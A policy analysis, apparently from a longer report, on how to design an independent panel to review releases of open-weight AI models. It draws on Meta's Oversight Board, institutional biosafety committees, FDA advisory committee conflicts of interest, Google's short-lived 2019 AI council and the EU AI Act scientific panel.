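Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* tracks progress on the 326 recommendations that the company had responded to by the end of 2025. Because a response can be a refusal, this total doesn't measure adoption, as the Board's 75% does. If the Board's rate applied to Meta's total, the company would have adopted about 245 recommendations, at least in part, and turned down or not yet acted on about 80.

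There are reasons to take the 75% figure seriously. The Board's data team uses its own method to track what Meta does, asks the company for proof, and in some cases has measured the effects. After Meta accepted that the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" (literally "death to Khamenei") was political rhetoric and stopped treating it as a threat, Instagram posts containing the phrase rose by 29% on the pages and accounts the Board compared. After Meta loosened its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly "martyr"), the daily number of widely seen posts using it rose by 19.5%.

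However, the evidence that Meta has carried out a recommendation comes from Meta, which does not always provide it. In June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had built the framework for handling elections that the Board had asked for. The Board welcomed this but had not seen the framework in use and could not say whether it worked. The Board also asked Meta to publish regular data on how accurately it enforces its rules against inciting violence, and Meta has not done so. The percentage also gives every recommendation the same weight, so a clearer notice to users counts as much as a change to how Meta treats its most powerful accounts. A release panel that reported its influence this way could score well even if developers rejected its most important recommendations.

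### The critics and the defence

In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, legal scholar Evelyn Douek writes that the Board's decisions look like court rulings but "technically bind no one", because the Board has no formal legal authority and exists at the whim of the company that made it. On this view, the word "binding" in the bylaws describes a promise. Meta appears to have kept that promise for more than 200 rulings, which partly answers the criticism. But the events of 2026 support Douek's point that the Board depends on Meta, since Meta put the Board's survival in doubt without having to defy a ruling.

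Meta can also change the rules that the Board applies. In January 2025, without consulting the Board, it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and permit some speech it had previously treated as hateful. In two later decisions on anti-trans posts, a divided Board agreed with Meta that the posts could stay up. A developer whose releases are reviewed against its own safety framework could similarly loosen that framework a month before submitting a model, with less publicity.

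Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, published at the Board's five-year mark, criticizes the Board for taking too few cases and sometimes needing most of a year to decide one. Its more serious criticism is that the Board did not respond publicly when people learned in 2025 that Meta's policies had let its chatbots engage in "sensual" role play with children, and that the company had projected earning $16 billion in 2024 from scams and adverts for banned goods. Meta disputes much of this kind of reporting.

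Platformer suspects that Board members stay quiet about scandals because of their pay. Klonick agrees, and thinks the post is "just a very nice paycheck" for many members, who would rather not lose it. Carozza, interviewed for the same article, instead points out that the founders liked to compare the Board to a supreme court, and courts don't comment on scandals that nobody has brought before them. He thinks the comparison has constrained the Board and would like it to speak more generally.

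The Board may also have kept quiet because these subjects were outside its remit. Its charter gives it only the powers listed there, which concern content and content policy, and neither a chatbot's training nor an advertising forecast fits easily within them. It could still have issued a statement. Outsiders cannot tell whether a body is keeping quiet to protect its budget or because a subject is outside its remit. A release panel could avoid some of this doubt if its charter required it to comment on serious incidents involving models it had reviewed.

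The evidence on the Board's independence is more mixed than Platformer's account suggests. The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* reports that the Board first greeted the January 2025 changes with a strangely cheerful statement, but in April criticised Meta for announcing them "hastily" and without explaining what human rights checks it had done. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, a group of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others, responded to the changes with an open letter calling on the Board's members to resign together because Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight".

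The Board has also kept criticising Meta since the cuts. In June 2026 it raised due process concerns about how Meta deactivates accounts, a type of decision it had only just begun to review (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*). In September it called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). In October it criticised Meta for removing posts about the "No Kings" protests in the United States and an election in Brazil. Meta attributed the removals to technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

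So the threat to its budget has not silenced the Board. These were all content questions, though, on which Meta expects criticism and has even asked for it. They also came just after the top-up had settled the Board's funding until 2028, so the next negotiation will be a better test.

The case for the Board is mostly a comparison with what came before it. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, recall that Facebook used to decide alone what billions of people could say, 95% of them now outside the United States. Klonick says that a campaign group with a complaint previously needed to know someone at Facebook, whereas now it has a public place to send it. Klonick gave the Board a C when Platformer asked for a grade, but said it had still been worth doing.

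### May it work for AI companies?

The people at Meta who founded the Board hoped other platforms would join, but none has. Yoshino tells Frazier and Klonick that he and his colleagues approached other companies and were repeatedly turned down. He says this was because the Board seemed to be under Meta's control, Meta would get the credit if another company joined, and rivals can read the Board's published opinions for free. Several platforms told Klonick that their reputations weren't bad enough to need the Board.

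In autumn 2025 the Board began talking to Meta about working for other companies, including AI developers. Meta would have to approve changes to the Board's legal documents. As of Engadget's April 2026 report, *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, Meta officials had not said whether they would.

The reason is in the Board's governing documents. The company agreement ties the structure to free expression and to "Facebook's content policies", and the charter limits the Board to the powers it lists. Changing the charter takes a majority of the trustees, a majority of the Board, and Meta. Meta's position is hard to explain, since according to Platformer it has long encouraged the Board to find other sources of money. Meta may not want a body carrying its name to judge its rivals, or to be judged alongside them, but agreeing would shift some of the cost. Another option under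 discussion in April was for the trust to set up a separate entity to serve other platforms.

It isn't clear that AI companies want the Board's services. Carozza described its talks with them in December 2025 as "really preliminary", and no company has publicly shown interest. Meanwhile, the Board has pursued work that requires no amendment. In July 2026 it published a study of whether leading AI models restrict free expression. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) presents the study as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. The Board's October letter to AI developers is part of the same effort.

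The lesson for a release panel is that the founding developer should not hold a veto over who else may join. Yoshino goes further and says that if the Board were starting today, Meta would not be its only funder. His concern about free riding matters less for model weights. A rival platform can apply the Board's reasoning about a slogan to its own users, but a ruling that one model is safe to publish is little evidence about a different model, which would need its own tests.

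### What carries over to weights

Meta's Oversight Board can review decisions after the fact because its remedies still work then. It can restore a post that Meta wrongly removed, or order the removal of one that Meta wrongly left up, which prevents most of the future harm even though some people will have seen the post. An order to withdraw an open-weight model does almost nothing once thousands of people have downloaded it.

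Under the bylaws, Meta may decide what happens to a disputed post while the Board considers it. The Board's investigation of Meta's "cross-check" programme shows the harm that leaving posts up during review can cause. The programme gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users an extra review before removal, and the posts stayed up in the meantime, sometimes for weeks or months. The Board pointed out that a post gets most of its views in its first days, so revenge porn or a credible threat did its damage before the review ended. Meta later cut most of the waiting times drastically. A panel reviewing open-weight releases would face the same problem if developers could release weights during the review, and faster reviews wouldn't help much, because copies can spread within a few hours.

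The Oversight Board picks the few cases it finds most important from user appeals and Meta's referrals. A release panel would instead need to review every model above some capability threshold before publication, because an appeal after release would come too late to be useful.

A panel reviewing open-weight models also could not use the Board's timetable. The Board has 90 days to pick a case and another 90 to decide it, or six months in total, while the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A panel that slow would in effect refuse most releases, because the models would be outdated before it decided. The Board's 30-day limit for urgent cases is closer to what a developer might accept, and it matches the longest review under the current American framework. But 30 days is a short time to test a large model properly, particularly if the panel has done no work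 on it beforehand.

Recommendations, the Board's most successful tool, are only partly suited to reviewing model releases. They work for Meta because it makes the same kinds of decision millions of times, so advice that comes too late for one post can still improve later decisions. A developer publishes only a handful of models a year. Advice could well improve how it tests and documents the next one, but a recommendation not to publish a model helps only if the developer follows it for that model. A 75% adoption rate is respectable for content policy, but it would be alarming if the rejected recommendations included those against releasing dangerous models.

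In the Board's most famous case, Meta suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol, then asked the Board to review the decision. The Board agreed that he had broken the rules, but held that Meta's rules did not allow an open-ended suspension and told Meta to reconsider the penalty. Meta then chose a new one. Sending a decision back to the company is reasonable when the suspension continues in the meantime. A release panel that sent back a poorly argued decision to publish would need to make clear that the developer could not publish the model until it returned with a better case.

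Some of the Board's smaller practices would transfer easily to a panel reviewing open-weight models. Its five-member panels give written reasons, including any dissent, and the whole Board can check a draft before it becomes final, which gives some protection against a panel's bad decision. The Board also assigns panelists at random and doesn't publish their names, which makes it harder for a company to pressure the people deciding its case. These two practices would be harder to copy for open-weight models, because a panel judging a model's virology capabilities needs virologists, and if the whole body has only two, the developer can guess who is on the panel.

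## What do biosafety committees show about review inside the institution?

American biology has relied for fifty years on institutional biosafety committees, which are run by the same institutions whose risky work they review, whereas Meta's Oversight Board reviews a company from the outside. These committees are the closest existing model for a release panel inside an AI developer.

Biosafety committees date from the early days of genetic engineering. In 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford warned that bacteria carrying foreign DNA might be hazardous. The same year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, formed a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. (Recombinant DNA is spliced together from different sources.) *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* dates the first NIH Guidelines, which required every funded institution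 to set up its own committee, to 1976. Many scientists preferred to police themselves. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) describes how major scientific organisations rallied to defeat a bill from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have given oversight to an independent commission.

### From registration to approval

Suppose a university virologist wants to add a marker gene to yellow fever virus, so that infected cells glow under a microscope. Under the rules that NIH sets in the April 2024 version of the Guidelines, the project goes through four steps:

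1. Registration. The virologist signs a document and files it with the committee. It gives the source and nature of the added DNA, the organism that will receive it, the carrier that will deliver it, any protein the new gene will make, and the proposed safety conditions.
2. Risk group. NIH sorts microbes into four groups by the harm they do to healthy adults. Group 1 microbes cause them no disease. Group 4 microbes are likely to cause serious or lethal disease that doctors usually can't prevent or treat. Yellow fever virus is in Group 3, where the disease is serious or lethal but a vaccine or treatment may exist.
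3. Containment level. Laboratories have four biosafety levels, and work of this kind on Group 3 viruses usually takes place at level 3. The risk group is only a starting point, though. The committee also considers what the added gene does, how much virus the laboratory will grow and how staff will handle it. If the virologist plans to infect animals, NIH recommends stricter containment.
4. Approval. The committee assesses the laboratory, its procedures and its staff's training. The virologist cannot start until the committee approves.

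Approval often comes with conditions. According to Nova Southeastern University's *IBC Minutes June 2025* (2025), committee members reviewing work with an engineered virus asked whether its vendor recommended biosafety level 2. They also pointed out that the written procedures did not say how much virus the laboratory would produce. They approved the project by six votes to none, pending changes.

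A few experiments need approval from NIH as well as the local committee. A researcher who wants to give a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on to control it needs the NIH Director's approval, which requires at least 15 days of public comment first. Researchers also need NIH's permission to work at a lower containment level than the Guidelines set, even if the local committee has no objection. Many low-risk experiments are exempt from review altogether.

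### Members, money and the private gap

A biosafety committee must have at least five members. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. No member may help review a project in which they take part or have a direct financial interest.

The institution controls nearly everything else about membership. At UNT Health, a Texas medical university, the vice president for research appoints members for three-year terms and can reappoint them repeatedly. NIH's membership rules don't protect members whose decisions annoy the people who appoint them.

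NIH enforces the Guidelines through its grants. If an institution breaks them, NIH can suspend or end funding for the project and for other recombinant research there, or require NIH approval before any such project starts. The rules also cover privately funded work there. One careless laboratory can put its colleagues' grants at risk, which gives a university a good reason to run its committee well.

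A company that takes no NIH money for this kind of research is free to ignore the Guidelines. However, federal law still controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, and Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, require everyone doing recombinant research to have a committee. GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), a study by Congress's auditors, found that only about half of the companies doing such research had registered a committee with NIH. Those that had registered were often more diligent than universities. For example, 73% of their committees had adopted emergency plans, compared with 41% in the public sector. But these companies had chosen to take part, and nobody surveyed the companies that had not registered.

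### The national committee that lost its vote

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) once provided a further level of review above the local committees. According to MIT's *NIH Guidelines Cheat Sheet* (2013), the most sensitive experiments then required approval by the local committee, review by the RAC, and approval by the NIH Director. The RAC also reviewed gene therapy trials, in which doctors put new genetic material into patients.

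The RAC lost its power over those trials first. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had legal authority to approve the trials, and NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) records a proposal to abolish the 25-member RAC and leave the decisions to the FDA. After public comments, NIH proposed keeping a 15-member RAC that would discuss novel experiments without approving them. In 2019 NIH ended its role in gene therapy review. By then only about 20% of the trials that local committees handled had gone through public review, according to NIH (2019). Under the current Guidelines, the most sensitive experiments go to NIH's staff and Director, and the RAC no longer has a separate review step.

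The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) became dispensable once a regulator with legal powers was making the same decision. An advisory panel for AI releases could become dispensable too if Congress gave an agency the power to block releases. That would mean losing the kind of public discussion the RAC held about new kinds of experiment.

### What happened when outsiders asked

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a small bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, asked 390 biosafety committees for their minutes, which the Guidelines require institutions to provide on request. Many refused, and some institutions seemed to have no working committee. Hammond told Undark that Utah State University, a centre of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting. The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* reports that under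 5% of 439 committees offered "adequate" public access. The total of 439 presumably includes later requests.

The Sunshine Project chose its own definition of "adequate", and a university that ignores an activist's fax may still run safe laboratories. According to a press article in GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), NIH officials gave the milder explanation that many universities had misunderstood broadly written rules. But that does not easily explain a committee with no record of meeting.

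Other researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that many of those that replied did not train their members, and many approved projects without the full committee's input, both of which broke NIH's rules. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions admitted that they had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee. The institutions reported this themselves, so the true picture was probably worse.

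In a smaller test in late 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and for permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had sent minutes. Four eventually did, and a fifth had them ready after almost five months. Yet the three meetings that Undark's reporter watched were serious. At Columbia University, for example, a community member asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had done enough to keep them apart.

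The evidence on outside members is also mixed. In the GAO survey, which 84% of 312 committee chairs answered, 76% said they would keep their outside members even if NIH did not require them. But most of those members had backgrounds in genetic engineering, which chairs valued least in an outsider, so they were independent of the university but not of the field. Undark similarly found in 2022 that scientists or biosafety experts held many of the community seats.

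Institutions seem to have larger biosafety teams than they did a decade ago, but more biosafety professionals spend little of their time on biosafety. *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals* reports that the share working alone fell from 30% in 2013 to 18% in 2024, while the share in the largest team-size category rose from 21% to 37%. Over the same period, the share spending a quarter or less of their time on biosafety rose from about 25% to 39%. The figures on working time are identical for 2023 and 2024, so one year's may be a copying error.

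NIH rarely looks for problems in biosafety committees. It promised site visits in the coming year in an undated memo, *rDNA Compliance Reminder*, but in 2022 an NIH official, Jessica Tucker, told Undark that the agency does not audit committees because "that isn't really our role as a funder". It does sometimes act when it learns of a problem. In 2007 it decided that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly and made the members review all the relevant research on campus again. Zach Adelman, who later chaired that committee, said researchers had been used to "rubber-stamping". He had to tell senior colleagues that their work fell short while he was seeking tenure, which depends on their approval. He still concluded that committees can work with a committed chair and the university's support.

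Some institutions hire an outside committee instead of running their own. The Guidelines require biosafety approval from each site of a gene therapy trial, and companies now provide this review to clinics for a fee. A company that often refused approval would presumably lose customers, which is also the worry about commercial ethics boards for human research. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* (Caruso, Myatt and Bierer, 2020) describes another arrangement, in which several institutions agree to accept one committee's ruling on a joint project. This saves time, but it would also let an institution that wanted to avoid strict review look for the most lenient partner.

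### Publishing the minutes

On June 1, 2025, NIH began posting the names and roles of every registered committee's members. It also told institutions to post the approved minutes of all meetings from that date, with any permitted redactions. People no longer have to request minutes by fax, and anyone can notice when they are missing. Readers can also check details that no annual report would mention. For example, Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2025) list six members present in July and seven absent.

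NIH has since proposed to replace the Guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, contains a draft policy that would cover nearly all laboratory work with human pathogens, whether or not they are genetically modified. Each institution would need NIH to approve a written assurance of compliance, valid for up to four years. It would also have to disclose whether an outside body runs its committee and publish its incident reports. The rule that committees have five members, including two outsiders, would stay.

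The draft would also ease some rules. A single committee member could approve certain lower-risk projects, according to a comparison with the current rules by NIH (2026). This would allow some of the shortcuts that the earlier surveys counted as violations. The change is sensible if it gives committees more time for dangerous work, and ABSA International (2026), the biosafety profession's main association, had asked NIH to avoid unnecessary paperwork. But the two oldest weaknesses would remain. The policy would still bind only institutions that take NIH money, and NIH's list of its own duties does not include routine inspections.

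The US government has stopped relying on local judgement for the most dangerous research. On July 28, 2026, the White House released a policy that restricts some research abroad and "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly work that could make a pathogen more harmful (summarised in Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). NIH describes the policy as an outright prohibition.

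### The same design at an AI developer

An AI developer could copy this structure fairly directly. It would set up a committee of at least five people, including at least two outsiders, and no team could publish a model's weights without the committee's approval. The team would register the model months before launch and describe its training, its abilities, its behavior with the safeguards removed, and the company's release plan. The committee would start from a capability tier, as biosafety committees start from a risk group, and adjust for the details of each model. A public regulator would set the tiers and decide the hardest cases.

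The containment rule is the most useful thing to borrow from biosafety committees. A committee can demand stricter conditions on its own authority, but it generally needs NIH's agreement to relax them. Similarly, a developer's committee could keep a model closed or limit who gets the weights on its own authority, but publishing weights above a certain tier would also need the regulator's consent. It makes sense to put the second check on release, because a committee that depends on the developer will probably lean towards it. The drawback is that no one would review a wrongful refusal unless the developer could appeal.

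NIH's draft would let committees approve lower containment on their own once NIH had approved it for the same biological agent. A regulator of AI releases should be wary of copying this rule, because each model differs somewhat from the last and small increases in risk add up.

Biosafety committees are well informed because they sit inside the institution. They see a project before it starts, and can inspect the laboratory and talk to the people who will do the work. Adelman's committee read protocols of 50 to 100 pages and sent them to experts elsewhere when nobody on campus knew the pathogen. A developer's committee could likewise follow a model through training, which would solve much of the problem of testing a large model in 30 days. Developers would no doubt object that outside members might leak trade secrets. In the GAO survey, 92% of chairs did not think their outside members threatened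 proprietary information, though few universities had secrets worth as much as a frontier model.

The same closeness makes the committee weak, more so at a developer than at a university. A university has many laboratories, so turning down one project does it little harm, whereas lax review could lose it a great deal of NIH money. An AI company has few models to publish, so a refusal might upset its whole business plan. Its managers would also have as much power over the committee as over any internal board.

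The threat of losing grants would not work on large AI companies, since they don't depend on them. NIH's other sanction, requiring its prior approval for an institution's projects, would transfer better. A developer that published a model without its committee's approval could be required to get the regulator's permission for every later release, though this would take a law. The requirement would also come too late for the first model. In the 1980s, a researcher at Montana State University released genetically engineered organisms into the environment without asking the university's committee or the Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1987 the GAO was still examining how that had happened.

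The Montana case also points to a limit in the evidence, because biosafety committees mostly make decisions about containment. The GAO noted that the Guidelines focused on containment and that opinions differed on whether the committees could review deliberate releases. About 45% of chairs thought it at least moderately important to have an ecologist on the committee, but only one committee had one. NIH's 2026 draft excludes deliberate release. Publishing weights is a deliberate release, so the record of these committees is a better guide to supervising a model's development than to the final decision to publish it.

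The regulator would need to be independent too. In 1976 a Cambridge city councillor, David Clem, objected that NIH had "a vested interest" in the research it was supposed to regulate. An American agency charged with promoting the country's open models would have the same conflict of interest if it also reviewed them.

Boston has a better arrangement for its most dangerous laboratories. Work at biosafety levels 3 and 4 needs approval from both the institution's own committee and an independent one convened by the city's public health commission. The city council also has 30 days to raise concerns about the riskiest research, though it had not done so by 2022. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the delays can frustrate scientists and that the local rules don't necessarily make anyone safer. She may be right about her own university, which voluntarily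 posts all its minutes, but the second committee matters more at less careful institutions. Unlike NIH, the city also does not fund the research.

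## Who should sit on the panel?

A release panel, like Boston's second committee for its most dangerous laboratories, would be useful only if its members understood the work and were independent of the organization under review. Such people are hard to find, because many of those who know most about frontier models learned about them while working for the companies that build them or with funding from those companies.

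### What the members have to know

The panel first needs an expert in model evaluation, because the rest of its ruling depends on the test results. The evaluator would mainly judge whether the developer tried hard enough to find dangerous capabilities. A developer that spends a weekend fine-tuning its model to be dangerous will probably find fewer of them than an attacker who spends three months on it, and a panelist who has never done this work might not notice that the testing was too weak.

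Biologists and cyber security specialists then have to judge what the results mean. A model can correctly describe every step of growing a virus and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, or it can supply the one practical tip that person lacks. In cyber security, the panel also has to estimate how defenders would use the model.

The panel should include people who build on open models, because they know what is lost when a release is refused. They can say, for example, whether a hospital needs the new weights or could manage with last year's. The panel also needs a lawyer to keep its rulings within its powers and its published standard. It should include members of the public too, because virologists cannot settle how much risk of an epidemic people should accept in exchange for cheaper software.

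In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) expect most company ethics boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. They add that management takes senior people more seriously, which matters most when a board can only advise, but that junior people often do the work. A panel of senior professors would therefore need staff who can run the tests.

Losing one specialist can leave a serious gap in a panel. The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. One of these committees considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, but it met without a cardiologist, partly because its only one had a conflict of interest. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, an article in the Journal of the American Medical Association, describes the case.

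### Who should have a vote

The developer knows the model best, but it also has the worst conflict of interest, since it would be voting on its own launch. At FDA meetings, the company presents its case and the committee votes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, similarly want companies to have structured chances to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. A developer needs only to be able to present its case and correct errors, not to have a seat on the panel.

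Employees of rival companies would understand the evidence well. But a company that sells access to closed models may gain customers when the panel refuses an open one, and an employee of a company that publishes its own weights may vote leniently in the hope of similar treatment later. Either would also see a competitor's confidential test results. FDA committees include an industry member who cannot vote. A release panel could include a nonvoting industry member when it discusses general policy, but should keep rivals out of reviews of particular models.

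Independent open-source developers have a stronger claim, because they would offset a panel's lean towards refusal. They resemble the patient representatives on FDA committees, who speak for people who need the drug. But patient representatives can have hidden ties to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) looked up the affiliations of the patient and consumer representatives who attended 234 FDA meetings between 2013 and 2022, in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the company whose drug was under review had funded the group.

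Representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meetings. About 2% of the FDA's disclosure form covers them, in a section headed "Other Involvements". Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed any votes. Still, open-source foundations also take money from technology companies, so a release panel should ask who funds a candidate's organisation as well as who pays the candidate.

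Governments have classified information about what attackers are attempting, and some have experienced testers. But an official with a vote would bring the government's other aims, such as promoting the country's own open models, into the panel's decisions. Foreign developers might also refuse to submit their models. A government liaison without a vote could brief members who have security clearance.

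Lay members do not always defer to the experts, despite the usual objection that they do. A Columbia community member, for example, asked how a laboratory would keep two coronaviruses apart. But a lone outsider may well keep quiet, so two lay seats are better than one. Both should go to real outsiders, unlike many of the community seats on biosafety committees.

### Experts who gain from a refusal

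Conflict-of-interest rules usually focus on people who would gain from approval, but some experts on a release panel would gain from a refusal. A former employee of a closed-model company may hold shares that lose value when a free model does the same job, and a consultant to that company has an interest in keeping its business. Security firms may also gain from alarm about open models.

Some experts have financial ties to companies that benefit from open models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a 2024 article on AI policy because five of its 17 authors did not disclose their business affiliations. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and cofounders of Databricks and Together.ai, which earn money from customers who use open models.

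The same paper reports that the large majority of academic computer scientists have taken money or a job from a big technology company. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, concludes from the industry's spending on academia and think tanks that the European Commission could not manage its experts' conflicts of interest and should avoid even the appearance of one. That is a good argument against relying on disclosure alone, but excluding everyone who has ever taken industry money would also exclude most of the people who could do the job.

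Free computing is easy to overlook as a conflict of interest because no money changes hands. A researcher whose work depends on a company's free credits or early access to its models can lose a great deal by annoying that company. The disclosure checklist in the research paper *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requires researchers to declare free computing and model access, past jobs, shares and relatives who work for AI companies, whether or not they think these ties mattered. That study needed only about $70 of paid access to models, which a Swiss public grant covered. Testing a frontier model costs far more, so a panel's evaluators are more likely to have accepted help from AI companies.

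### How ties affect votes

The best evidence on whether financial ties change votes comes from the FDA. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compared members who had declared financial interests with members who had none, adjusting statistically for several factors.

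Members whose only financial interest was in the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, were more likely to vote in its favor than members without ties (odds ratio 1.49). If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, a member tied only to the sponsor would have about a 60% chance. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would raise a 50% chance to about 83%. Members with financial interests in both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members without ties.

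According to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), the Milbank Memorial Fund's press release for Pham-Kanter's study, owning shares in a drug's sponsor or being paid to speak for it was also associated with voting in the sponsor's favor. Earlier, smaller studies had found no significant link. Pham-Kanter's data can't show that the ties caused the votes, since companies presumably invite experts who already like their drugs onto their advisory boards. A panel has reason to exclude people with such ties whether or not the ties influence their votes.

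She also found no detectable bias among members with ties only to competitors. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, which covers FDA meetings from 2001 to 2004, found that members with ties to a competitor were about 20% more likely than untied members to vote for the drug under review. This may be because people with any industry tie tend to be friendlier to industry in general. Neither study supports the fear that experts tied to a company's rival will vote against that company's product.

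I would not be very confident applying that finding to open weights. When a company releases a new heart drug, its rivals can still sell theirs, but free weights threaten the entire business of selling access to models.

 

Conflicts of interest rarely decided the outcome. In the 2001 to 2004 data, removing the conflicted members from meetings that had any would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but it would never have reversed the result. A 2005 meeting on three painkillers was an exception. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members, and without them the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three.

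Excluding people with conflicts of interest may leave a panel with too little expertise. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a weak link between members' ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and the opposite link when they used a broader one. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their ties did. They also report that after an act of Congress in effect shut out members with conflicts, the average expertise on the committees fell sharply and votes for approval went up, though other things may have changed at the FDA in the same period.

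Excluding experts with current industry ties is easier when many qualified people have none. On the FDA's gastrointestinal drugs committee, members with conflicts cast about a third of the votes in the late 1990s and about a tenth in 2016 to 2020, according to *Characteristics and conflicts of interest*. Fewer people understand frontier models than gastrointestinal drugs, so a release panel should be strict about current ties and more lenient about past ones.

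*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes usable conflict-of-interest rules for a confidential panel at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Members would have to step aside if they had co-authored a paper with a submitter in the past five years, received funding from the submitting organisation in the past two, held more shares than an ordinary index fund would provide, or had a close relative on the organisation's staff. The rules on funding and relatives apply only to the submitting organisation, so a member on a closed-model company's payroll could still rule on a competitor's open model. A release panel should extend those two rules to every company that develops or sells access to frontier models. It should also adopt the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people moving between industry and auditing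 in either direction.

### Google's nine-day council

Experts can also have political commitments, which financial disclosure forms don't show. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists political and ideological conflicts among the problems that need more research. Google ran into such conflicts in 2019.

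On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on hard questions such as facial recognition. The council planned to meet four times that year. The members Google named included a philosopher, a privacy researcher, a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a company making autonomous defence systems, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*).

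Google employees objected most strongly to James, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. The privacy researcher, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew on 30 March. By 1 April, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed a protest letter, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board* puts the eventual number of employee signatures at nearly 2,500. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after launching it.

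MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have chosen the two disputed members to please its right-wing critics. Google's announcement described the members' careers but not how it had picked them or what each would do, so it could say little to defend a choice when people questioned it. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a separate formation committee appoint the first members. Giving every seat a stated purpose would also help, since critics would then have to argue that a member could not do the job. A panel whose members needed the approval of the developer's employees would not be independent.

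### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union took care in recruiting its scientific panel of independent experts, which advises on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a public call for candidates and caps the panel at 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area gets one to three members if qualified people apply, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from those countries.

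The Commission announced the first 60 members in June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Eleven come from outside the area, including Canada, China and the United States. Most work in universities, and the others in public bodies, independent research or civil society. According to the European Commission, industry and campaign groups have a separate Advisory Forum, which keeps people who represent an interest apart from people who assess evidence. Nearly all the fields of expertise the Commission lists, such as capability evaluation and cyber offence, concern risks or how to measure and reduce them. That suits a panel whose main job is to raise alarms, but a release panel with the same membership would have few people who could explain the drawbacks of refusing a release.

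The regulation bars panel members from being employed by an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any time during their term. Members must also declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including relevant facts about close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes an earlier draft as barring "financial or other interests" in a provider, but the final text dropped those words. Members must therefore declare shares in a developer, but the regulation does not explicitly ban them from holding any.

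The rule is also limited to members' own contracts, although some members work for organisations that test models by arrangement with developers. In January 2026, for example, Michael Chen worked at METR and Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research. Nothing suggests that either is biased, and excluding such people would deprive the panel of some of its best evaluators. But a release panel should at least keep them off cases that involve their employers' clients.

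### Size, hours and pay

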